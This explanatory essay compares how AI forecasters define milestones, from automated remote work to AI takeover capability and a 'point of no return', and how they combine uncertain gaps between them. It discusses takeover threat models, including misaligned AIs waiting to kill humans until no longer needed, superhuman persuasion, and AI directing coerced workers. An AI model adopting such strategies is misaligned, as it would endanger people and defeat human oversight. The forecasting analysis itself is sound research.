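# From automated remote work to a possible AI takeover: how forecasters estimate the time between milestones

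## The milestones and the order in which they might come

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control of the world against people's wishes. This could involve human extinction, but AI systems could also take control and leave people alive. Researchers who consider a takeover possible usually forecast its date indirectly, by naming a series of milestones, which are levels of AI ability or use, and estimating the gap in time between them. A ten-year gap between AI that can do most office work and AI that could seize control would give governments and companies a decade of visible warning, whereas with a six-month gap they might still be debating unemployment when AI becomes able to seize control.

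In a simple version of the sequence, a company trains an AI system that can do the job of almost anyone who works entirely at a computer. The company sets many copies of it to work on AI research, and they design better systems. After some rounds of this, the systems outperform the best human experts in nearly every intellectual field. At some point in this process, they become capable enough that they might well succeed if they tried to take control and nobody had prepared for it.

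Forecasters agree more on the milestones than on their order. Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts a research milestone first, namely AI that helps an AI company as much as if its human staff worked ten times faster. Next comes AI able to automate virtually all remote workers, and then AI so capable that "immediate AI takeover is very plausible (in the absence of countermeasures)". Greenblatt's median estimates for the two later milestones were 1.5 and 2 years after the research milestone. The research milestone can come first because companies can train AI specifically for machine-learning engineering long before it can pick up any job as flexibly as a person does.

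### What the milestones mean

Remote work automation is the point at which AI could do nearly all the jobs that people now do entirely by computer. It doesn't require robots, since remote workers receive and deliver everything through a screen. Forecasters set different thresholds for "nearly all". Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, in *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023, asked about 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed then. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, uses 90% of knowledge-work jobs and calls AI at that level AGI (artificial general intelligence). The last few percent probably include the jobs that are hardest to automate, so the 99% version could arrive much later than the 90% version. The list of jobs should also be tied to a date, because people could otherwise keep delaying the milestone by inventing new jobs around whatever AI does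 badly.

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Forecasters often split it into coding and research taste, which is the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from their results. For coding, the forecasting group AI Futures Project uses a milestone called Automated Coder, meaning AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. For research as a whole, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely solely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They all think this second milestone is likely to arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress much.

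Beyond research lie milestones for ability in general. Top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or ASI, is much better than the best humans at those tasks. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model of AI progress, gives "much better" a numerical meaning: the distance from the best humans up to an ASI must be twice the distance from the median professional up to the best humans. For its related research milestone, the group measures such distances in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread on a bell curve:

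*s*(AI) − *s*(best) = 2 × [*s*(best) − *s*(median)]

If the median researcher stands at zero and the best at 3, the AI must reach 9. No human comes close to 9, so the number is more an indication of how far beyond human ability the group means to place the milestone than a threshold someone could test.

TED-AI also has a more practical test. The group imagines placing the AI in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It counts as TED-AI if it could then fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. This test makes "AI can do remote jobs" and "AI matches the best experts" the same milestone, so the gap between them is zero by definition. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt objects that the test may be weaker than the group intended. Greenblatt also requires the AI to beat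 the top human expert at purely remote work in any reasonably important field of R&D.

Other forecasters treat the two separately. Alexander estimates a separate "superhuman gap", which starts at the 90% milestone for knowledge work and ends when AI clearly outdoes the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. Different systems can count in different fields, such as one AI for physics and another for music. Alexander's strictest milestone is AI that, given its own laboratories and factories, could advance technology by a century in one year. The AI company Anthropic calls its version of the beyond-experts milestone "powerful AI". As quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, this means AI that is more skilled than the most capable humans, with enough computing power to run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Because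 the description covers quantity and speed as well as skill, a single brilliant but expensive system would not meet it.

Takeover capability is the point at which AI systems that tried to seize control would have a realistic chance of succeeding at once if no special countermeasures were in place. This point is hard to define, partly because people disagree about what counts as a takeover. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, therefore proposed self-sufficient AI as a more concrete target in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. AI systems are self-sufficient if they, with their chips, power plants, mines and robots, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. AI systems that killed everyone before reaching self-sufficiency would soon run out of electricity and spare parts. Yet Cotra thinks AI systems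 could plausibly take over while still depending on people for physical work, so takeover may become possible before self-sufficiency.

### Cotra's three levels for any field

Several of these definitions rest on a thought experiment in which someone removes either the people or the AI from a workplace. Cotra (2026) turned this into a general scale in *Six milestones for AI automation*. Cotra notes that removing all the people from farming would still cut output by 100%, even though tractors and harvesters raise yields enormously, because the machines can't run without people. The scale begins at the point where removing all the people would cut output by less than 100%. The table adds invented numbers for a field in which people and AI together produce 100 units and people without AI produce 40.

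| Level | What AI alone produces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | More than nothing | 5 units |
| Parity | More than people alone | 45 units |
| Supremacy | More than people and AI together | 105 units |

The losses from removing each side need not add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. In the adequacy row, removing the people cuts output by 95% and removing the AI cuts it by 60%. At parity, people are probably still better at many important subtasks, and a company that fired them would be worse off, though it would be even worse off without its AI. Supremacy already exists in chess, where leaving the human out wins the most games per dollar.

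Cotra had earlier defined "full automation of AI R&D" as the point at which firing all of the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. In the example, AI alone would then produce more than 75 units, which is somewhat beyond parity. Greenblatt adopts parity but compares the effect of firing the humans with that of going back to the AI of 2020. He uses "full automation" only for the point at which firing the humans would slow progress by only about 5%.

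Cotra applies the scale to two fields, AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. AI production means the whole chain of chips, factories, equipment and power plants behind AI systems. The full text in Planned Obsolescence points out that adequacy in AI research could pass without anyone noticing, because no company would test for it by handing its research over to AI when AI could barely manage it. At the other end, supremacy in AI production would require such a wide range of physical and scientific skills that people would be worse than useless at almost any physical goal. By then every country would depend on an automated military, and Cotra thinks takeover would be trivial for AI systems that wanted it. Greenblatt uses a related milestone, "AI stack + conflict parity", which also requires AI to matter more than people in winning wars.

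### Three distinctions

Work is automatable when AI could do it, and automated when AI does it. In the 2023 dialogue, Cotra specifically asked about AI that could replace remote workers, whether or not it was already in use everywhere. Alexander calls the delay between the two the diffusion gap, and measures it from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it does half of them. The delay probably varies widely between workplaces. Daniel Kokotajlo, who took part in the dialogue while working at OpenAI and now forecasts with AI Futures Project, guessed that AI R&D would go from 99% automatable to automated in about a day unless someone deliberately slowed it. A commenter who uses language models in industry, replying to Greenblatt, gave a range of one to ten years for most remote work.

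The difference can affect how much warning people get of a takeover. Alexander's median superhuman gap is shorter than the median diffusion gap, so in most of the futures Alexander expects, superhuman AI exists before human-level AI has finished spreading through offices. Someone who watched only employment figures would then get the warning late. The self-sufficient AI milestone, however, requires deployment by definition, so capable systems do not meet it if people still build and repair the power plants. Cotra considers this an advantage and expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of being able to.

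Whether AI systems could take over is a separate question from whether they would try and whether anybody would stop them. Alexander first asks when humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them, then gives a 20% chance that the first AIs at that level would want to, given present safety efforts. A forecaster can therefore expect takeover capability soon and still think a takeover unlikely. Greenblatt sets aside the question of opposition by adding the condition "in the absence of countermeasures". Countermeasures are steps taken specifically to prevent a takeover, such as monitoring AI systems, securing them, limiting their deployment or training them to have safe goals. With these in place, AI systems might have almost no chance of taking over, even if they would have a realistic chance without them.

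Slowing AI development is also a countermeasure, and it would change when the milestones arrive. In August 2026 AI Futures Project announced that it would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible in all its future forecasts. It had previously been unclear about this. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of its forecasters were assuming none. If a forecast made on the new assumption shows a short gap between milestones, that is not evidence that governments will fail to lengthen it.

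AI systems might seize power in one move, or people might gradually hand over so much of the economy and government that they could no longer take it back. The point of no return is the moment after which people could no longer stop AI from taking control, and Alexander's definition covers both routes. Kokotajlo has argued that this is the date that matters to anyone trying to prevent a takeover, and that it could fall years before AI rules anything. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that a slowdown becomes politically impossible, while safety techniques fall further behind. No fighting has taken place by then, and the AI may still be too weak to win a fight. Kokotajlo concedes that people could lose their influence over several years, in which case any single date is an approximation.

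The point of no return can therefore come before or after takeover capability. When AI first has a realistic chance of seizing control, people might still be able to shut it down or restrict it in time, and the point of no return has not passed until they lose that ability.

### Kokotajlo's four events

A reader of the 2023 dialogue remarked that people often take it for granted that 99% of work becomes automatable before humanity is dead, without noticing that they are assuming anything. How much work, the reader asked, would be automatable at the time AI could overpower humanity? Kokotajlo replied by separating four events:

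- (a) AI could do 99% of the tasks of 2023 that people can do remotely.
- (b) AI could do 99% of all the tasks of 2023, physical work included.
- (c) AI does 99% of all the tasks of 2023.
- (d) AI could overpower humanity.

Kokotajlo's best guess was that the milestones would come in the order a, d, b, c, with the first three in the same year and possibly the same month.

Kokotajlo places the automation of remote work before the ability to overpower humanity because he thinks the latter probably requires a fully general agent that can do difficult, original R&D. This assumes that no narrower ability would be enough. Alexander partly disagrees. He thinks the easiest route to the point of no return is superhuman persuasion, which might arrive before full superintelligence. The order also assumes that an AI able to do original R&D could do nearly every ordinary remote job. But AI skills have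 so far been uneven, and with the threshold at 99%, persistent weaknesses in 2% of jobs would be enough to delay (a) until after (d).

Kokotajlo puts the ability to overpower humanity before the automation of physical work because it probably does not require sophisticated robots. Power stations would still need to be run after a takeover, and the assumption is that people would be persuaded or coerced to run them until machines could. Cotra and Lee discuss such an arrangement in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, in which AI makes all the high-level decisions and directs people through cameras and earpieces. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything cost-effectively, but hopes and expects that people would refuse to accept it. If they did refuse, AI would need robots first, and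 (d) would come after (b).

The claim that (a), (d) and (b) would fall within one year is much bolder than the claim about their order. It requires AI to go from desk work to nearly all physical work in months, which seems plausible only if AI that can do original research then solves robotics very quickly. Cotra expects a similar but slower change, in which AI that emerges from automated research should learn new skills, including the control of robots, from far less data than today's systems need. Lee expects hardware to cause delays, mainly because of touch, durability and the cost of repairs. Event (b) requires only that AI could do the work, so it has to wait for a good enough robot but not for factories to produce hundreds of millions of them.

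Actual automation comes last because AI could overpower humanity without first replacing everyone at work, and because replacement is slow. Kokotajlo expected that there would be too little computing power to fill all the jobs at once, that employers would not lay people off immediately, and that factories would need time to build the robots. The assumption is that institutions and factories change more slowly than AI ability improves. Of the four assumptions, this one has the most support from ordinary experience.

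However, AIs may not act in the same order in which they gain these abilities. Kokotajlo added that a coalition of powerful misaligned AIs, meaning AIs whose goals conflict with people's, would plausibly wait to kill humans until it no longer needed them. Humanity could then live through (c) in apparent prosperity, years after losing the ability to defend itself. A takeover could also prevent (c) by ending the human economy before AI has filled it.

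### How a definition moves a date

Cotra warns that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change in its definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast". If two reasonable definitions of a milestone are met three years apart, choosing the later one lengthens a 30-year forecast by a tenth but triples an 18-month forecast. The problem has therefore grown as forecast dates have come closer. In November 2026, *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported a wave of shortened forecasts, including a warning from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano of potential takeover within 6 to 12 months.

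In April 2026, Cotra guessed that AI would reach adequacy in AI research within the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within a further year. "AI can do AI research" could describe any of the three, and the strictest reading takes more than twice as long to arrive as the loosest. The choice of field matters about as much as the level. According to Redwood Research's post, Cotra's median for parity is early 2030 in AI research and the middle of 2032 in AI production. The choice between parity and the stricter "full automation" matters far less. Greenblatt gave parity in AI R&D a 30% chance by the end of 2028 and full automation 26%, presumably because progress at that stage would be so fast that the extra requirement adds little time.

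Definitions can also make people seem to disagree more, or less, than they do. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, the most sceptical participant in the 2023 dialogue. Erdil put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both regarded the difference as modest. Yet Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, and a listener who heard only that figure would wrongly think Erdil expects a decade of little change.

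Gaps between milestones also need careful comparison, because each depends on two definitions. Greenblatt's medians for remote work automation and for a plausible takeover are half a year apart, while Alexander's median time from AGI to the point of no return is ten years. Much of this difference is real disagreement about speed, but some comes from the definitions. Greenblatt measures from the automation of virtually all remote workers to the point when a takeover becomes very plausible in an unprepared world. Alexander measures from the automation of 90% of knowledge work to the point when people have no plausible chance left of preventing a takeover. Alexander's interval starts earlier and probably ends later, so it would be longer even if both forecasters expected the same events in the same years.

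## The arithmetic of joining uncertain gaps

Greenblatt's half-year is the difference between two medians, whereas Alexander's ten years is the median of the gap itself. In AI forecasts, the difference between two medians is usually longer than the median gap, sometimes several times longer. Greenblatt's median gap is therefore probably under half a year, which would mean the two forecasters disagree more than their figures suggest.

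The relation between the dates themselves is simple:

date of later milestone = date of earlier milestone + gap

If all three were known numbers, subtraction would give the gap. But each is uncertain, so a forecaster has a probability distribution for it, meaning a range of possible values and how likely each one is. The median is the value with a 50% chance on either side. Subtracting one median from another doesn't generally give the median gap.

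### Why medians do not add

The trouble comes from long right tails, which occur because a milestone can't arrive before today but could be delayed by decades. For example, in December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project forecast that Automated Coder would most likely arrive in the early 2030s, with a median of mid-2032. The 10th percentile was five years before the median, and the 90th was more than fifty years after it.

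Suppose remote work automation is 2, 5 or 20 years away, each equally likely, and takeover capability follows 0.5, 2 or 15 years later, also equally likely. If the two periods are independent, meaning the length of the first gives no information about the second, there are nine equally likely totals.

| Time to remote work automation | Gap of 0.5 years | Gap of 2 years | Gap of 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
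| 2 years | 2.5 | 4 | 17 |
| 5 years | 5.5 | 7 | 20 |
| 20 years | 20.5 | 22 | 35 |

In order, the totals are 2.5, 4, 5.5, 7, 17, 20, 20.5, 22 and 35, so the median is 17 years. The medians of the two gaps, 5 and 2, add to only 7. Someone who saw only the medians for the two milestones, 5 years and 17 years, would infer a gap of 12 years between them, but the median gap is 2 years.

The total is 7 years or less only if neither period takes its longest value. Each period has a two in three chance of being shorter than that, but the chance that both are shorter is only four in nine. So at least one period will probably take its longest value, even though each one alone probably won't. With five such periods, the chance that none takes its longest value is about 13%.

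The example exaggerates the effect because each step has only three possible values, so the total jumps straight from 7 to 17. If each period instead had a constant chance of ending and a median of 5 years, the median total would be about 12.1 years. The difference between the medians would then be 7.1 years, compared with a median gap of 5 years. The effect can even reverse. If two independent delays each have a 49% chance of lasting zero years, a 41% chance of lasting one year and a 10% chance of lasting ten years, each has a median of one year. Their total also has a median of one year, so the difference between the medians is zero.

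Averages, unlike medians, always add. In the nine-sum example, the two averages are 9 years and about 5.8 years, which add up to about 14.8 years. But a few very late outcomes can dominate an average, and the average is infinite if there is any chance that the milestone never arrives.

Using the most likely date for a milestone causes a similar problem. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario around the year they then thought most likely for AGI, although their medians were somewhat later. Alexander's more recent forecast in Astral Codex Ten puts AGI in 2031 in the most likely scenario, but gives a median of 2034. A reader who takes the dates in such a scenario for medians will expect AGI earlier than the forecasters did.

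### Greenblatt's two figures for one gap

In April 2026 Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, put his median for AI R&D parity in early 2031 and his median for TED-AI about 3.5 years later. But his median for the time between them, if parity arrives before 2035, was only around 1.75 years. By that estimate, if parity does arrive before 2035, a safety team that planned on 3.5 years to prepare would have an even chance of getting half that or less.

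Long tails explain part of this difference, and the condition about 2035 probably explains some too. Greenblatt thinks early parity and a short gap tend to go together, so excluding futures in which parity comes late also excludes many of the long gaps.

How much each effect matters depends on how strong that tendency is. Suppose that in the nine-sum example short periods always go with short ones, middling with middling and long with long. Only three totals remain, 2.5, 7 and 35 years, and their median is 7, so the median total equals the sum of the two medians. But excluding the 20-year case would cut the average gap from 5.8 years to 1.25, whereas with independent periods it would not change the average. Greenblatt's view seems to lie between these extremes. He would expect an even smaller gap if parity came as early as mid-2028.

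### Does early arrival go with fast progress afterwards?

Forecasters call the rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence "takeoff". The main reason to expect milestones that arrive early to go with a fast takeoff is that both may have the same cause. If AI is good at speeding up AI research, it starts to help before it can do the whole job, which brings the first milestone forward, and its continued help shortens the gap to the next one. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* models the first of these effects, and finds that AGI arrives sooner when the model includes the work AI systems do before AGI.

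One piece of evidence can affect both periods. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast dates earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that's right, it is a reason to expect both automated research sooner and a shorter period after it.

The AI Futures Project's model contains this correlation. In its December 2025 simulations, 17% of futures were ones where better research taste alone could drive a very strong feedback loop, with each doubling of AI's contribution to research taking less than about 70% as long as the one before. Among the futures that reached superhuman coding in 2027, the share was 35%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the group built in some of the correlation by assuming that how fast AI improves at coding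 is linked to how fast it improves at research taste.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra also expects slow takeoff to go with later dates. On the slow view Cotra describes, AI has to automate the physical production of chips and machines before the feedback loop becomes strong. However, comparing forecasters can hide the correlation. Cotra thinks the people with the very earliest dates for AGI tend to use a less demanding definition of it, which makes their gap to superintelligence look longer.

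Kokotajlo doubts the correlation, even though it is in the model he helped build. If AI takes decades to reach the relevant thresholds, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then, and the first methods to reach them will probably use it inefficiently. AI could then improve extremely fast by making better use of existing hardware. Researchers call this unused potential a compute overhang. OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* used the same argument to favor short timelines, since a smaller overhang would make takeoff slower. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it was trying to build AGI, but this doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

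In the nine-sum example, the opposite pairing would match the 2-year wait with the 15-year gap and the 20-year wait with the half-year gap. The totals would be 17, 7 and 20.5, and the median would again be 17. But the overhang argument applies mainly to long waits. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* treats the overhang as plausibly lower now than later. If AI automates research in 2027 or 2028, an overhang will have had little time to build up, so the argument from a shared cause seems stronger for the earliest dates. Both arguments could be right, in which case gaps would be short after very early and very late arrivals and longer in between.

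### Multiplying probabilities

Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25% chance that the point of no return follows in less than three years. Multiplying these seems to give about a 6% chance of reaching the point of no return by 2030. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten did the same calculation with the diffusion gap, for which Alexander gives the same odds, and another commenter wondered whether the odds multiply that way.

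If the two events are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives 6%, but that covers only the futures in which AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and the gap is under three years. It leaves out futures in which AGI arrives in 2028 and the gap is 18 months, or AGI arrives in early 2027 and the gap is three and a half years. So 6% is a lower bound. If Alexander's probability is spread evenly within each of the intervals he gives, adding the missing cases raises the total to about 8%.

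Correlation makes a much larger difference. If the earliest quarter of AGI dates always came with the shortest quarter of gaps, the chance by the end of 2030 would be 25%. If early AGI usually came with a long gap, the chance could be below 6%, and the product would no longer even be a lower bound. We can't tell from the two separate forecasts alone which of these is closest to what Alexander believes.

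### Gaps that overlap or change order

Some milestones require two processes that run at the same time, so the wait is the length of the longer process, not the sum of both. Alexander thinks the point of no return probably requires either superhuman AI with wide diffusion, or a still stronger superintelligence with some unknown amount of diffusion. He calls his estimate for this milestone "a hand-wavey attempt to multiply some of the others".

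Alexander gives a 75% chance that superhuman AI arrives within ten years of AGI, and a 50% chance that AI is doing half of knowledge work by then. If these are independent, the chance of both is 37.5%. Alexander gives a higher chance, 50%, that the point of no return comes within ten years. This could be because the two events are correlated, or because there are other routes to that point, such as superhuman persuasion. If either of two routes would be enough, the wait lasts only until the first is complete, so each extra route brings the date forward.

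Milestones can also arrive in the opposite order from their medians. Suppose one milestone takes 2, 5 or 20 years and another takes 3, 7 or 25, independently and with equal chances. The second is later at the median and every other percentile, yet it comes first in three of the nine combinations, such as 3 years against 5. So a forecast that gives takeover capability a later median than remote work automation may still include many futures in which takeover capability comes first. In those futures the gap is negative, and a forecaster who allows only positive gaps will put takeover capability too late.

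Simulation deals with most of these problems. The AI Futures Project uses the Monte Carlo method, repeatedly drawing a value for each uncertain quantity and working out the resulting course of AI progress. Each simulated future has its own date for every milestone, so the group can measure the gap within each one and then take the median of those gaps, instead of subtracting one median date from another.

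Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also adjusted the model's results by judgement in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident that Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030, and cut the probability from 70% to 60%. He did this by reweighting the simulated futures, which left the gap within each one unchanged. If simulations in which Automated Coder arrives later also tend to have slower takeoffs, this reweighting lengthens the typical gap too. He also gave each simulated takeoff a 25% chance of having a minimum length of six months, to allow for unknown steps that researchers can't do in parallel.

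### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Forecasts also differ in what they assume about politics. Greenblatt's April forecasts allow for ordinary regulation, unlike AI Futures Project's full-speed forecasts, but they mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI, which he says may be a mistake. Using either kind of forecast to predict what will actually happen also requires estimating how likely a slowdown is and what effect it would have.

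For example, suppose a milestone has an 80% chance of arriving by a certain date if nobody slows development and a 20% chance if somebody does. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall probability is:

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%

When forecasters add two gaps together, they need to estimate both under the same assumptions. If they added a full-speed gap to a date that allows for slowdowns, the result would be neither a full-speed forecast nor a forecast of what will happen. Slowdowns probably also become more likely later in the sequence, since governments will have more reason to act once AI can do most office work. If so, a full-speed forecast is more likely to be wrong about the later gaps than about the first milestone.

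A slowdown wouldn't necessarily lengthen every gap, either. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* points out that a moratorium on large training runs would directly increase the compute overhang. A pause before remote work is automated could therefore delay that milestone but shorten the gap after it, unless the pause also limited the supply of chips.

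## Forecasts written out link by link

A few forecasters have published figures for more than one milestone, or for a single late one, along with their reasons. The table gives the main figures with their definitions. Most come from the forecasters' own writing, but Christiano gave his in public lectures, which *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes at length, and in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

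| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2023 | AI could replace 99% of the fully remote jobs of 2023 | Median 4 years |
| Cotra, 2023 | Same | Median 13 years |
| Erdil, 2023 | Same | Median 40 years |
| Alexander, 2026 | AGI: AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Alexander, 2026 | AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | After AGI: 25% under 3 years, 50% under 10 |
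| Alexander, 2026 | AI is obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | After AGI: 25% under 1 year, 50% under 4, 75% under 10 |
| Alexander, 2026 | AI with its own laboratories and factories could advance technology by a century in a year | After AGI: 25% under 2 years, 50% under 10, 75% under 50 |
| Alexander, 2026 | Point of no return: people have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wants to eliminate them | After AGI: 25% under 3 years, 50% under 10, 75% under 50 |
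| Cotra, April 2026 | Parity in AI research | Median early 2030 |
| Cotra, April 2026 | Parity in AI production (chips, factories, power) | Median mid-2032 |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Parity in AI R&D at the leading company | Median early 2031 |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Parity in the AI supply chain and in winning wars | Median late 2034 |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Median 50 years, under 10% within 20 |
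| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year if nobody slows down |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI has taken over | Nearer 10% than 1% within a year; about 50% within three years at full speed |

### The 2023 dialogue

By 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the question, but their median forecasts ranged from about 2027 to about 2063. Habryka and colleagues held a three-hour written exchange to find out why the forecasts differed.

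Kokotajlo and Cotra used much the same method. They estimated how much computation it would take to train AI that could do the work, and when companies would have that much, counting better algorithms as a reduction in the amount needed. Kokotajlo's central estimate of the computation needed was a few factors of ten lower than Cotra's, partly because he thought developers could do most of the training on very short tasks, such as balancing a broom, where feedback comes in under a second. They would then add a comparatively small number of tasks lasting up to a million seconds, or about twelve days. Training would take far more computation if AI had to learn long tasks mostly by attempting them, since feedback on a task like running a company may take months or years.

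Cotra had come to largely agree with this view by the time of the dialogue, so disagreement about it can't explain the whole nine-year difference. She still thought AI was bad at learning from new information in the middle of a task, and that hostile inputs could break it too easily. She had also noticed that products built on language models were arriving about two years later than she had pictured. Kokotajlo admitted that he too had underestimated how much tedious work companies would have to do, but he thought it would cause a delay of only a few years.

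They also disagreed about whether AI would reach the milestone while training runs were still easy to enlarge. Companies could enlarge them quickly by buying more of the chips already on sale, but within a few years this easy growth would end and they would need the chip industry itself to expand. Kokotajlo thought AI would probably reach the milestone before then, and Cotra thought it would more likely come afterwards. Because progress would be slower once the easy growth ended, a small disagreement about the computation required can become a large one about dates. Habryka judged that the disagreements about products and easy growth probably explained some but not most of the difference between the two forecasts.

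Erdil's figure of 40 years came mainly from doubt about Davidson's compute-based model. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think the model had captured most of what mattered. If he had been sure of that, he would have more or less agreed with Cotra. If the model was wrong, he saw no other clear path to such AI, so he defaulted to the long delays expected of a technology that nobody has a concrete plan to build.

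A planner who heard only Erdil's 40-year median would not see this split. If Cotra's view implied an 80% chance of reaching the milestone within 40 years, Erdil would have to give only a 20% chance in the case where the compute-based model was wrong, so that his overall chance came to 50%. He would also have to give at least a 25% chance of reaching it within 13 years, because he put half his weight on a view with a 13-year median.

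Erdil also thought Kokotajlo had left too little room for things to go wrong. He cited Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. Kokotajlo replied that nobody halves the slope of a trend like Moore's law just because people tend to underestimate how long projects take. All three agreed that they would shorten their forecasts substantially if transfer learning got much better, for example if an AI trained on one kind of video game could then learn another very quickly.

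The participants also forecast when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023. One reader took Kokotajlo's graphs to mean that this would come about four years after the automation of remote work, and asked what would take so long if AI was going to overpower humanity almost at once. Kokotajlo answered with the list of four events, the first three of which fall within a year. The list is his most specific claim about the gap, but he worked it out after making the forecast, when he tried to reconstruct his reasoning.

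The two longer forecasts have since shortened. Erdil's more recent median for full automation is 2040. Cotra wrote in a later comment that her forecast had shortened mainly because AI agents were improving almost twice as fast as she had expected at tasks that take a few hours.

### Do Alexander's gaps fit together?

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that AI is in a sense already smart enough for most knowledge work, since it can answer questions in quantum physics. He thinks it falls short because it gets confused, makes things up and lacks initiative. Trends in the length of tasks that AI can complete suggest that AGI will arrive in the early part of his range. The later part allows for a shortage of computing power around 2028, problems with memory and continuous learning, and the chance that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

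He bases the superhuman gap partly on chess and Go, where AI took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone. He starts his diffusion estimate from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to reach most jobs after becoming invaluable for them. Because AI has spread faster so far, he settles on ten years, a figure he expects experts not to object to too strongly.

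The chance Alexander gives for reaching the point of no return within ten years of AGI is higher than the product of his chances for superhuman AI and diffusion. The mismatch is larger at three years. He gives a 25% chance that AI is doing half of knowledge work by then, and linear interpolation between his one-year and four-year figures gives about a 42% chance of superhuman AI. If these were independent, the chance of both would be only about 10%, yet he gives the point of no return 25%.

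Correlation could explain all of this only if fast diffusion nearly always went with fast progress to superhuman AI. Alexander offers some support for that, arguing that companies were slow to adopt computers because they needed IT departments, security experts and specialist software, whereas AGI could do that work itself and even train the staff. Superintelligence, which he gives a 25% chance of arriving within two years, might also bring the point of no return before most offices have adopted AI.

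The long end of his forecast is harder to explain. He gives a 25% chance that people could still stop a hostile AI 50 years after AGI, but only a 25% chance that superhuman AI takes more than ten years. Unless these two groups of futures almost entirely overlap, superhuman AI exists in some of his futures for at least four decades without a point of no return. Regulation might make this possible by keeping AI out of important systems, and he attributes almost all of the long diffusion gaps to regulation. But such a long delay fits badly with his view that superhuman persuasion alone might be enough to reach that point.

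His most likely scenario has AGI in 2031 and more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s. Superintelligence arrives around the same time, and the point of no return comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s. Each step takes about as long as his median estimate or somewhat less, as expected of a most likely scenario.

Together, though, these differences put the scenario's point of no return between a few years and two decades earlier than his own probabilities imply. His median date for AGI plus his median gap gives 2044, which would be the true median if later AGI always came with a longer gap. If the date and the gap are independent, the median is around 2060, give or take about five years depending on how one spreads the probability within his wide intervals.

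### From automated research to automated industry

Cotra's forecast starts with AI research instead of ordinary office work. In April 2026 she wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached adequacy in research. She expected supremacy to follow parity quickly because parity would in effect give the field millions of researchers instead of today's thousands. Once the resulting AI systems could easily learn physical skills, automating production would mainly require building enough machines and deploying AI in enough places.

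If supremacy in research comes a year after her median for parity, it arrives in early 2031, about 18 months before her median for parity in production. AI would have only that long to become more important than people across mines, chip plants and power stations. Subtracting medians gives only a rough figure, and the two processes could overlap, since companies are already trying to automate physical work.

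This is faster than the forecast Cotra gave in her discussion with Timothy B. Lee, where she put the chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years at 50%. Adequacy in AI production means almost the same thing as self-sufficiency, and it comes before parity, for which her median was only about six years away. She may have changed her mind between the two forecasts, or she may require more of a self-sufficient AI than just the ability to keep production going.

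Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. He thinks that even after there is a prototype robot with all the abilities of a human body, it would take 10 to 20 years to produce the 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots required. On Cotra's dates, the whole physical step takes a couple of years. But she thinks very intelligent AI might skip humanoid robots by developing small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee is much more doubtful that AI could discover such technology quickly.

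Greenblatt's medians are later than Cotra's, by about a year for research and more than two years for the physical milestone. His two medians are nearly four years apart, compared with about two and a half for hers. Some of the difference may be because his physical milestone includes warfare, and therefore strategy, tactics and logistics. He allows a brief period for adapting robots and factories to new uses, but the AI must be capable of fully autonomous manufacturing.

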